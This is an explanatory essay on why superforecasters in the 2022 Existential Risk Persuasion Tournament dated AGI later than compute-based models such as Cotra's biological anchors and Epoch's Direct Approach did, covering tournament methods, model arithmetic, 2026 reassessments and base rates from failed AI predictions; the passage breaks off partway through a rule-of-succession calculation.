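# Why superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected AGI later than compute-based models did

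## The 2022 tournament and the dates its superforecasters gave

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Researchers disagree about exactly what counts as AGI, and their forecasts of when it will arrive have differed by decades. Some forecasts come from asking people, and others come from compute-requirement models, which estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a system and when a developer could afford them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built the best-known of these models in 2020, using comparisons with biological brains. Cotra's median date for "transformative AI", meaning software with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, was 2050. In 2022, Cotra moved it to 2040.

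That same year, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, asked superforecasters similar questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate short-range forecasts in the tournaments of the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded. The median superforecaster expected an advanced AI system in 2060. In a survey soon afterwards, superforecasters gave AGI in a stronger sense only a 13% chance by 2070. Both answers are later than Cotra's, but they answer different questions, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on which one is used.

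### Who took part

The XPT had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reverses these two figures, but later FRI publications give them correctly. The breakdown of experts by field adds up to 80: 32 in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate and 15 generalists who study threats to humanity. In addition, 88 superforecasters answered the compulsory question on human extinction from AI, more than the 80 Hadshar counts in total.

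The superforecasters had earned their record on questions about elections, prices and protests, mostly looking no more than a year or two ahead. They had not been tested on forecasts several decades long, and had been tested little on technical subjects. "Expert" is a looser label than "superforecaster". FRI wrote to academic laboratories, companies and think tanks and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that about 500 people applied and research assistants then judged who counted as an expert, and in which subjects. Karger calls the result a convenience sample and does not claim that it represents AI experts in general.

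Both the experts and the superforecasters who took part were probably more likely than their peers to take these risks seriously. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that, according to the full report, about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. If many others declined for the same reason, the superforecasters who did take part were, if anything, more worried about AI than other superforecasters.

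Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, did not notice substantial expertise in machine learning among the other participants. The experts McCluskey met seemed to have been chosen for their respectable publications on some catastrophic risk. McCluskey rated them above pundits and politicians, though perhaps not by much, and felt at least as well informed about AI risk as any of them. McCluskey encountered only a small share of the participants and already thought that most people underrated AI, but this impression is consistent with the number of experts who answered. Only two AI experts forecast the largest amount of computing power used in any AI experiment, alongside 33 superforecasters and five experts from other fields. On most questions, superforecasters made up more than 55% of those answering, and McCluskey suspected that this put mild peer pressure on the AI experts.

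The imbalance grew during the tournament because 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thinks the dropouts make any measurement of how far people changed their minds unreliable but affect the final medians little, because those who stayed changed their forecasts so little.

### Stages and payments

Each participant first forecast alone. FRI then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams, with experts from different fields working together, and asked them to revise their forecasts. In the third stage, it combined these into teams with both superforecasters and experts. In the fourth, the teams looked at one another's forecasts and could update again. Participants gave reasons for their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote over five million words.

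Everyone had to answer the questions on existential risk. FRI randomly assigned each person some of the other 45 or so questions, which included the ones on AI dates, and let them add more, so only 32 to 34 of the 89 superforecasters gave a date for advanced AI.

Participants debated entirely in writing on a website. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, remembered a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waits of more than a week for a reply. McCluskey thought participants had largely run out of things to say after a couple of weeks, although the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. Karger, who read the discussions as an administrator, saw some excellent exchanges and others that resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood.

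FRI paid for accuracy in two ways. The first was for questions that resolve by 2030, for which it set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. These bonuses use a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting exactly what they believe. The usual textbook example is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. If someone believes an event has probability q and reports p, their expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

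That method doesn't work for an event in 2060, because ten dollars in four decades' time gives people little reason to work harder today. Before the tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had noted that feedback on the accuracy of existential risk forecasts comes slowly, and that good stand-ins for distant outcomes are hard to find. FRI addressed this with reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what another group of forecasters will say. Karger and colleagues had already tested it on three groups of 500 members of the public. The first group received no reward for accuracy, the second was paid according to the real outcome, and the third was paid for matching superforecasters' forecasts. The second and third groups did about equally well, and both did better than the first.

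The trial used questions that resolved quickly. When reciprocal scoring is applied to AGI dates, a forecaster who privately expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the panel will settle on 2060 earns more by predicting 2060. It is hard to say how much this affected the headline dates. Karger explained that on the extinction questions, FRI collected each person's own belief without payment and asked separately for predictions of what superforecasters and experts would say. Hadshar describes the AI timeline forecasts as incentivised, with reciprocal scoring as the method for long-run questions. McCluskey recalled that payment on the later questions depended on how close a forecast was to the median of participants the forecaster had not interacted with. McCluskey thought this encouraged groupthink and gave forecasters a reason to ignore evidence that is hard to put into words, but also thought the financial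 incentive was too weak to matter much.

Over the tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, and the spread of their answers about Bostrom and AGI fell by 42%. Among AI experts, the spread grew by 35% and 207% respectively, but only nine of them answered the question on advanced AI and five the one on Bostrom, so one or two people could have produced those increases. The narrowing among superforecasters is better supported, but it doesn't show that good arguments persuaded them, because deference and the scoring rule would also have narrowed the range.

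To encourage persuasion, FRI also gave cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most helpful. Even so, few people changed their minds much on the questions about risk.

### What the forecasters put dates on

In question 44 FRI asked when the first unified AI system to pass four tests would be trained, tested and publicly known. The system must

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human;
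- answer questions well across many fields of expertise;
- do well on the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises;
- learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old and difficult Atari game, in at most 100 hours of play.

"Advanced AI" below means this target. It is narrower than what people usually mean by AGI, since a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to run a business or a laboratory. But one team pointed out that probably nobody would set out to build a system with exactly these four abilities, so the first system to pass all the tests might have to be much more capable, and its developers might not prioritize the Atari game.

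For Question 51, forecasters had to predict whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, by 2050 or by 2100. If Bostrom says nothing clear, a panel of experts will guess what he would say. The question included no tests for AGI, so each forecaster had to guess both what AI would be able to do and what Bostrom would count as AGI.

After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, FRI sent participants a survey that offered no reward for accuracy and involved no discussion. FRI defined AGI in the survey as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that brings about an equally profound transformation. It defined transformative AI (TAI) by growth alone, as any scenario in which world output in some year is more than 15% above the highest output of any earlier full year. Recent growth has been about 3%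 a year. "Survey AGI" and "survey TAI" below refer to these definitions.

The table gives the group medians that Hadshar reports, with the number of people answering (n).

| Forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tournament** | | | |
| Advanced AI, median year (90% interval) | 2060 (2035–2120), n = 32–34 | 2046 (2029–2097), n = 23–24 | 2046 (2029–2100), n = 9 |
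| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8%, n = 27–32 for all three dates | 85%, n = 12–15 | 87%, n = 5 |
| Growth above 15% in some year by 2100* | 2.75%, n = 34 | 16.9%, n = 10 | 25%, n = 5 |
| **Survey** | | | |
| Survey AGI by 2070 | 13%, n = 78 | 25%, n = 59 | 20%, n = 23 |
| Survey TAI by 2070 | 3.75%, n = 78 | 16%, n = 58 | 15%, n = 23 |
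| Growth above 15% in some year by 2100 | 3%, n = 78 | 10%, n = 58 | 5%, n = 23 |

*\* Only participants who later answered the survey.*

The interval for advanced AI comes from forecasters' own 5th and 95th percentiles, so a typical superforecaster gave about a 5% chance of such a system before 2035. The groups differ most in relative terms on the shortest horizon, where superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030 and AI experts gave 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists these two forecasts among those to watch when the next questions resolve. Both groups underestimated progress on the AI questions that have already resolved, superforecasters by more.

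The superforecasters' timelines depended heavily on which target they were asked about. They gave advanced AI an even chance by 2060. There is no median date for Bostrom's verdict, but a straight line between their 2050 and 2100 answers reaches roughly 42% at 2070 and crosses 50% at about 2077, compared with about 2056 for the experts. They gave survey AGI a 13% chance by 2070, and survey TAI 3.75%. The same group's answers, given within a few months, can therefore be quoted as evidence that it thought powerful AI was about as likely as not by the 2060s, or that it thought this very unlikely by 2070.

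None of the four matches Cotra's target exactly. Survey TAI shares its name with Cotra's target, and Cotra also had very rapid growth in mind, but a forecaster could expect AI to match human workers by 2050 and still doubt that world output would ever grow by 15% in a year. The 3.75% therefore reflects views about both AI and economies. Advanced AI requires too little, since a system might pass its four tests without transforming anything.

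The most comparable forecast comes from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. On the day the XPT closed, its median was 2028 for a "weak" version of AGI and 2040 for a "strong" one. The XPT's criteria were stricter than the weak version's and looser than the strong version's, so the superforecasters expected AGI at least 20 years later than Metaculus users did. The superforecasters were closer to AI researchers, whose median forecasts in three surveys published between 2017 and 2019 ranged from 2060 to 2068, although for a harder target, machines that outperform people at every task.

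### Answers that conflict

Some differences between rows are not due to definitions. Survey TAI means a year of growth above 15%. Superforecasters gave it a 3.75% chance by 2070, but in the same survey they gave growth above 15% a 3% chance by 2100. These forecasts are inconsistent, because any such year before 2070 also falls before 2100.

Taking medians does not explain this inconsistency. If every respondent had given the longer period at least as high a probability as the shorter one, the median for the longer period would also have been at least as high. Seventy-eight superforecasters answered each question, and if they were the same 78, some of them must have contradicted themselves. The gap was larger among the experts, whose medians were 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100, and larger still among the AI experts, at 15% and 5%. The most likely cause is the wording, because one question made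 people think of transformative AI, while the other mentioned only growth, which encourages people to consider economic history. The superforecasters' inconsistency is small in percentage points, but it means that the difference between 3% and 4% is not very meaningful.

The forecasters' answers about AGI itself also conflict. About 26% of superforecasters gave survey AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, yet about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI will arise within the next 50 years (by the end of 2072). Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. The two extra years cannot explain these gaps. People seem more willing to agree that AGI will arise than to give a strictly defined version of it at least a 50% chance.

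The figure drops from roughly 42% for Bostrom's verdict to 13% for AGI as the survey defined it. The definition must explain part of the drop, since full and cheap substitution for human labour is a demanding standard and Bostrom might be satisfied with less. The change in respondents may explain some of the rest. Only 26 to 31 of those who answered the survey had forecast on question 51 in the tournament, and people who chose to add AI questions to their list may have been more inclined to expect AGI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, while the survey was open, and that should have raised the figures, so news does not explain the drop.

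Hadshar notes that participants generally gave later dates when FRI asked them directly about AGI or TAI than when it asked indirectly. The indirect forecasts came with incentives and months of discussion, which is a reason to prefer them. The direct forecasts came from more than twice as many superforecasters and were about what most readers care about. Which to use depends on what one wants to know. For a comparison with models that predict when someone could train a very capable system, 2060 and the Bostrom figures are the better guide, because they depend much more on whether such a system exists than on what the economy then does with it.

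### What a team rationale is evidence of

To learn why the superforecasters expected AGI so late, most readers depend on the rationales, in which each team summarized the main arguments its members had made on a question. A rationale is good evidence that someone on the team made an argument, and often of what others said against it, but it is poor evidence of how many people believed the argument or how it affected their forecasts.

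The teams were mixed by the time they wrote these summaries, so readers cannot tell whether a doubt about deep learning came from a superforecaster, an AI researcher or a specialist in nuclear weapons. The summaries are also vague about how many people held each view, with phrases such as "some teammates" and "a few forecasters", and they do not give the number of years an argument added to anyone's date. One team recorded the idea that humanity may live in a simulation whose operators would block "full" AI. Hadshar lists this idea and doubts about scaling up current systems as separate arguments for longer timelines, but the two are unlikely to have moved the median equally.

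Some arguments hardly bear on the median. One team explained that the latest date in its forecast for advanced AI was "never", because some members put the long-run chance of human extinction above 5%. That is a sound reason for a very late 95th percentile, but it does little to explain why the median was 2060 rather than 2045.

Few people will read the rationales in full, and the public knows them mainly through FRI's summaries. Karger warned Rodriguez and Harris that analysts had searched millions of words for patterns, and that their own understanding of the debate shaped the summaries. Hadshar also notes two places where an argument for early AGI was wrongly tagged in the source material as an argument for lower forecasts.

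Hadshar quotes nine teams, which allows a rough count of their arguments. Seven raised the doubt that scaling up current methods will be enough, though three of those seven did so under questions about AI catastrophe or extinction, not about dates. Five mentioned the poor record of past AI predictions, two raised a shortage of training data, and one raised the simulation. A single member could have put an argument on a team's list, but an objection raised by seven of the nine teams was at least common among the people who gave these dates.

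## How compute-requirement models produce a date

Compute-requirement models assume that scaling up current methods will be enough to produce AGI, which most of the teams doubted. The date then depends on how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) the training takes and when a developer can pay for them.

### From a budget to a probability

Nobody knows how much compute the training would need, so the modeller begins with a training-requirements distribution, which spreads probability over a wide range of amounts. These amounts assume the methods of a fixed base year. The modeller then estimates three quantities for each later year t:

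- D(t), the dollars a developer would spend on the largest training run;
- C(t), the FLOP that one dollar buys;
- A(t), the factor by which better algorithms have cut the compute needed since the base year.

Their product is the effective compute a developer can afford:

E(t) = D(t) × C(t) × A(t)

The probability for year t is the share of the training-requirements distribution at or below E(t). If 46% of the distribution is at or below what a developer could afford in 2050, the model gives a 46% chance by 2050.

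Suppose, for simplicity, that training the system takes exactly 10³³ FLOP with the methods of 2025. Suppose too that the largest run in 2025 costs $1 billion and that a dollar buys 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists as the starting values for Cotra's model. That run uses 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The requirement is about 260,000 times larger, or 18 doublings away. If spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double every 2.5 years, each contributes 0.4 doublings a year, for a total of 1.2. The gap therefore closes in 15 years, which gives a date of 2040.

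If the requirement is a thousand times larger, at 10³⁶ FLOP, the developer needs ten more doublings, which take a little over eight years and move the date to 2048. In general, multiplying the requirement by k delays the date by log₂(k) ÷ g years, where g is the number of doublings per year.

In this example, halving the growth rate changes the date more than a thousandfold mistake about the requirement does. If each of the three quantities took five years to double, the first date would move from 2040 to 2055 and the second from 2048 to about 2072.

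### Four premises

The calculation gives a date for AI only if four things are true. Later sections refer to them by number.

1. Some affordable amount of compute is enough to train the system with known kinds of method.
2. Spending, chip prices and algorithms keep improving at the given rates.
3. No other input, such as training data, runs short first.
4. The year in which the compute becomes affordable is close to the year in which the system exists, or transforms the economy.

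Premise 1 is a form of the scaling hypothesis, and *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a survey of such forecasts, finds that both models described below rely on it. A modeller does not have to be certain of the premise, and can assign some probability to compute requirements that nobody will ever be able to meet.

Premise 3 is more flexible than it looks. A reviewer commenting on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the forum post in which Cotra announced the 2020 model, argued that someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can still use the model by shifting probability towards very high compute requirements and replacing the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. The arithmetic works, but the date then depends mostly on a forecast of data supply.

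Premise 4 links affordable compute to the arrival of transformative AI. In its summary of Cotra's work, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes affordable compute as a stand-in for the date of transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, likewise introduces this research in *Forecasting transformative AI* as an attempt to forecast the year by which someone will develop such AI. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview for the podcast AXRP, Cotra defined the target as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. That is about 32% growth a year, roughly twice the threshold for survey TAI. E(t) contains nothing about how an economy responds to a new technology, so the whole step from a trained system to 32% growth depends on premise 4.

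### Cotra's biological anchors

The best evidence that a certain amount of computation can produce general intelligence is that brains exist. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used several comparisons with biology to set the requirement. Three of them imagine a neural network of about the brain's size and multiply three numbers:

training FLOP = F × h × n

F is the computation the network does per "subjective second", meaning the amount of experience a person has in one second. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and the model uses ten times that because 2020 network designs were probably less efficient. The number of training samples, n, comes from a scaling law in which n grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. Cotra assumed about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. A commenter on *Two-year update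 on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra's 2022 post, gives the resulting median as 22 trillion samples.

The remaining number, h, is the effective horizon, the amount of experience the network needs to get one sample of feedback on whether it did well. A network that predicts the next word gets this feedback immediately, while one that learns to master new skills might have to work at each skill for months. With a horizon of 32 seconds, in the middle of Cotra's short range, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2 × 10¹³, or about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Cotra's medians range from about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to about 10³⁸ for long ones, and Cotra called the horizon the biggest source of uncertainty in these estimates.

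| Hypothesis | What sets the requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain over a human lifetime, raised about a thousandfold | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium and long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after hours or days, or after months or years | 45% together |
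| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the hypotheses predicts | 10% |

Cotra then removed requirements that developers could already meet. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*, took about 10²³ FLOP and roughly $1 million to train. If that much compute were enough for a transformative system, some company would probably have built one. Cotra therefore set the probability below 10²³ FLOP to zero and reduced it between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions at higher values. This removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime hypothesis and 10% under the short-horizon one.

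The last row of the table is Cotra's allowance for premise 1 being false. Cotra defended keeping it as low as 10% by pointing out that AlphaStar's training run used less computation than animal evolution used in an average second. If no method could get more capability from the same computation than evolution did, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Cotra thought 25% defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. The AlphaStar comparison is good evidence that training a narrow skill can take far less computation than evolution did, but it is weaker evidence about general intelligence, which is what the doubters on the XPT teams had in mind.

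To forecast spending, Cotra started from a $1 billion training run in 2025 and asked what a company might pay if it thought it could build a transformative system. The largest technology companies held $50–100 billion in cash and could borrow several times that, so Cotra estimated that spending on the final training run could reach about $100 billion by 2040. A hundredfold increase in 15 years means a doubling every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to two, but Hadshar lists the model's value as 2.5.

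Spending cannot keep growing that fast forever, so Cotra capped it at 1% of the output of the world's largest economy, citing the Manhattan and Apollo projects as precedents. After reaching the cap, spending grows with that economy at 3% a year. In the example with the larger requirement, spending would reach the cap in about 2047, assuming US output of about $21 trillion in 2020. Total growth would then fall from 1.2 to 0.84 doublings a year, and each further thousandfold increase in the requirement would add 12 years instead of eight. Cotra also capped FLOP per dollar at 10²⁴, but at these rates it would not reach that limit until around 2070.

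Algorithmic gains have limits too, and these differ between hypotheses. If training needs little compute, as the lifetime hypothesis implies, better algorithms can reduce the requirement less. The time algorithmic progress takes to halve the requirement also varies, from 2 to 3.5 years. Cotra therefore calculated E(t) separately for each hypothesis, found the share of that hypothesis's distribution below E(t), and added up the shares, weighted as in the table.

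The model gave about an 8% chance of affordable compute by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors* puts the 50% point at 2052, and Cotra's overall median was 2050. Other reasonable inputs gave very different answers. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists Cotra's figures for 2036 as 2% (conservative), 18% (best guess) and 45% (aggressive), and gives 2090 as the conservative median.

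Cotra identified errors that could make the model's dates too late or too early. The long-horizon hypothesis "errs conservative", in Cotra's words, because it assumes that researchers find no shortcut for teaching long tasks, which makes the chance of TAI too low. Extending past trends in chips and algorithms also makes it too low, because profitable AI would attract more money for research into both. The dates could be too early because Cotra did not try to model outside events that might halt AI research. A commenter on the 2022 post pointed out that if regulation caused a 20-year delay, any date that ignored this possibility would look badly wrong. Cotra trusted the chip forecast only to about 2040 and spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model.

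### Why Cotra moved to 2040

Two years later, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* explained the ten-year move in Cotra's median and raised the chance of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The main reason was that Cotra now thought a less capable system would be enough. Cotra had pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. By 2022 Cotra thought automating most machine learning research would be enough, because such a system could speed up AI progress and so lead quickly to the rest. For example, if people would need ten years to get from that system to an artificial scientist, AI that made the field ten times faster would shorten this to one year.

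The new target also made short horizons more plausible. Cotra had expected that a transformative system would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and that training this ability would take a lot of compute. A system that writes code for AI research might not need it. Cotra therefore gave significant weight to the possibility that scaling up language models would be enough, with a horizon of about one second instead of 32. At the growth rates in the worked example, cutting the compute requirement by a factor of 32 brings the date forward by four years.

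Another change corrected the 2020 report's hardware estimates, which had assumed an outdated chip, rental prices higher than large companies pay, and too low a figure for how much of a chip's capacity developers use. Together these errors overstated the 2020 price of compute by a factor of almost ten, enough to delay the projected date by nearly three years at the same rates. The figure of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar already includes the correction.

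Cotra also noted that progress in deep learning had not stalled since 2020. Cotra would probably have deferred to superforecasters and similar groups on near-term milestones, but progress on several benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted. Some evidence pointed towards later dates. New scaling results implied that a network of a given size needed more data than Cotra had assumed, and companies had been slower than expected to turn language models into useful products.

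Most of the ten-year shift therefore came from a lower compute requirement, and little came from faster trends. Commenters asked whether algorithms were improving faster than the model assumed, since newer data suggested that efficiency doubled every year. Cotra had left that rate largely unchanged, apart from expecting more investment to raise it. Cotra also named two opposing personal biases, a reluctance to move too far from a published forecast and a social circle in which most people expect AI soon.

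### Epoch's Direct Approach

The Direct Approach, which Epoch released in May 2023, uses the same affordability calculation but bases its compute estimate on measurements of language models instead of the brain. Scaling laws describe how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as training compute grows. As the errors shrink, a judge has to read more to tell the model's writing from a person's. If the model's excess error is ε per token (a token is a word or part of one), an ideal judge who starts undecided needs roughly ln(r) ÷ ε tokens to become confident at odds of r to 1. To reach odds of 9 to 1, the judge needs about 220 tokens if the excess error is 0.01, and about 2,200 if it is 0.001. The modeller chooses a length, such as that of a scientific paper, at which imitating human writing would amount to doing the intellectual work, and then calculates the compute needed to imitate writing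 of that length.

This avoids guesses about nematodes and horizons but relies more on premise 1. The scaling law must hold far beyond the models researchers have measured, and a system that writes like a scientist over several thousand words must be able to do what scientists do.

*XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the default inputs for Epoch's Direct Approach model. The largest training run in 2023 costs $60 million, and spending then grows by between 34% and 91% a year. With these inputs and similarly fast progress in algorithms, the median date is 2036. The probability rises by only 10 percentage points between 2050 and 2100, from 70% to 80%, whereas Cotra's rises by 32 points. Fast growth meets most of the plausible compute requirements early, so the remaining probability is mostly the chance that the requirement is too high to reach. Epoch's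 staff described the defaults as an extrapolation of past trends, not as their own overall view.

### How the models look in 2026

Nobody can yet score the dates, because AGI in the sense of full substitution for human labour has not arrived, but the growth rates are easier to check. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concluded that Cotra had been right about the importance of scaling and roughly right about spending and chip prices, but that a median in the 2050s was no longer plausible.

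Alexander drew on John Crox's 2025 assessment of Tom Davidson's later model, which added AI's contribution to AI research. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, with algorithms improving by about 30% a year. According to Epoch's data, effective compute actually grew 10.7-fold a year, as compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. In the worked example, growth of 10.7-fold a year would close the gap of 18 doublings in a little over five years instead of 15.

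Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, expecting progress on a broad, poorly defined goal to be harder. Later research found that progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and much faster at the frontier.

Cotra expected spending to grow much more slowly after the first billion-dollar run, so the inputs for the years after 2025 multiply to growth of only 2.1- to 2.5-fold a year, well below the 3.6-fold that Alexander attributes to the model. If spending keeps up its recent pace instead, the model will have been too cautious about spending as well as algorithms.

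Alexander also revisited earlier criticism, including the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the anchors were meaningless and that a new paradigm would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replied that no such paradigm had appeared by 2026. He added that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the result, because the extreme anchors cancel out. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, had argued more narrowly that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for highly uncertain growth rates. His criticism has held up better. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median.

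One critic replied that Alexander had been too generous. Averaging estimates reduces error when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but it does not help if the method behind them has no connection to the answer. The critic thought the evolution anchor, most of which is computation by nematode worms, should have made readers suspicious of the rest. The critic also argued that test-time compute, which lets a model work on a problem for longer after training, was the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted. A commenter disagreed, because running a model for longer soon costs more than hiring a person.

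The arithmetic supports Alexander's explanation of why the date was wrong, since an error in growth rates can easily shift the date more than a thousandfold error in the requirement. It doesn't show that the anchors measured anything, and Alexander allowed that their average may have been plausible by luck. E(t) does omit test-time compute, since it counts only training. If developers can make a model more capable by running it for longer, AGI may arrive before the training budget reaches the supposed requirement.

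Some forecasters have kept the affordability calculation but changed how they estimate the compute requirement. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that forecasts when an AI will be so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. The model's developers estimate the effective compute needed from the length of the coding tasks that existing systems can complete, rather than from comparisons with the brain.

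## Base rates and the record of failed AI predictions

The affordability calculation does not account for how earlier AI forecasts turned out. Five of the nine teams cited this history as a reason for later dates. They were appealing to a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. People have predicted human-level AI many times since the 1950s, and it has not arrived by any of the predicted dates that have passed.

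### What the teams argued

Hadshar quotes one team whose members disagreed mainly about how far back to look. A few expected advanced AI within a decade because of the impressive models released in the previous year or two. The others pointed out that the idea of AI was about 75 years old and that many optimists had underestimated the difficulties in that time.

Another team wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism". Two teams gave the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil as an example. One of them cited his predictions for 2019 but also stressed that technology forecasts are not always too optimistic. Both teams claimed his record was poor, but neither counted his hits and misses. The team that was split over how far back to look also named Kurzweil, but as someone who had studied the subject long enough to deserve some deference.

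That team also noted that experts tend to be optimistic about the speed of progress in their own field. Karnofsky expected AI much sooner than the superforecasters did, but he had a related worry. In *AI Timelines*, he compared relying only on AI researchers for these forecasts to relying on solar energy companies to forecast climate change.

The same argument came up when teams discussed whether AI might cause a catastrophe. Hadshar lists the poor forecasting record among the main reasons forecasters gave for doubting that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. Other forecasters replied that recent progress had been faster than predicted. One team wrote that AI researchers had often accomplished seemingly impossible tasks within a decade or two.

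Sceptics also compared AI with the internet, whose effect on GDP had fallen short of predictions. They inferred that people who expect the largest effects from a new technology are usually wrong. This is an objection to premise 4, because engineers did build the internet and most of the world adopted it. It gives reason to doubt survey TAI, which is defined by growth, but little reason to expect advanced AI in 2060 rather than 2040. The internet is also only one case, and a base rate would have to include others, such as steam power and electricity.

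### How optimistic the forecasts were

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original sources and found that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. Some early predictions were as bold as their reputation suggests. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be tackling the hardest problems in science by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994.

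Other famous examples are weaker. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but he also expected people to keep their advantage in many jobs, including some manual work and face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

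In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and another 32% within 50. The remaining 42% correctly expected it to take longer. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that captured specialist knowledge in a narrow field. For long periods of the 75 years, therefore, there were few predictions of AGI that could have failed.

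The surviving forecasts are also a poor sample. Of the 65 in the collection Muehlhauser examined, 46 came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Most early AI publications contain no forecast, and Muehlhauser thought sceptical researchers may have been less motivated to write one. If so, the record makes the field look more optimistic than it was.

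It is easier to check whether Metaculus users were too optimistic. One team suspected that these users underestimated how hard it is to build a single system that does many things well, and another team cited a 2021 analysis of their record. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), that analysis covered 64 resolved questions and found only weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress. Prieto examined 69 resolved questions from a tournament with prize money and found no overall bias. Forecasters had expected too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, but too little improvement on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. They were therefore too pessimistic on the questions most similar to the tests for advanced AI. However, most of the questions covered only the next few years, so they are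 weak evidence about a date in 2040.

The complaint about relying on a year or two of impressive models also applies better to the Metaculus forecast than to Cotra's. One team noted that new models had brought the Metaculus date for AGI forward by 15 years within months. Cotra moved her forecast to 2040 mainly because she lowered her estimate of the compute required.

### From a run of failures to a probability

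The rule of succession is the simplest way to turn a run of failures into a probability. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied it to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose that each year of AI research has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. After n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1 ÷ (n + 2).

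AI research conventionally dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which makes 66 years without AGI by 2022. The chance that the next 48 years also bring no success is

67/68 × 68/69 × … × 114/115 = 67/115 ≈ 58%

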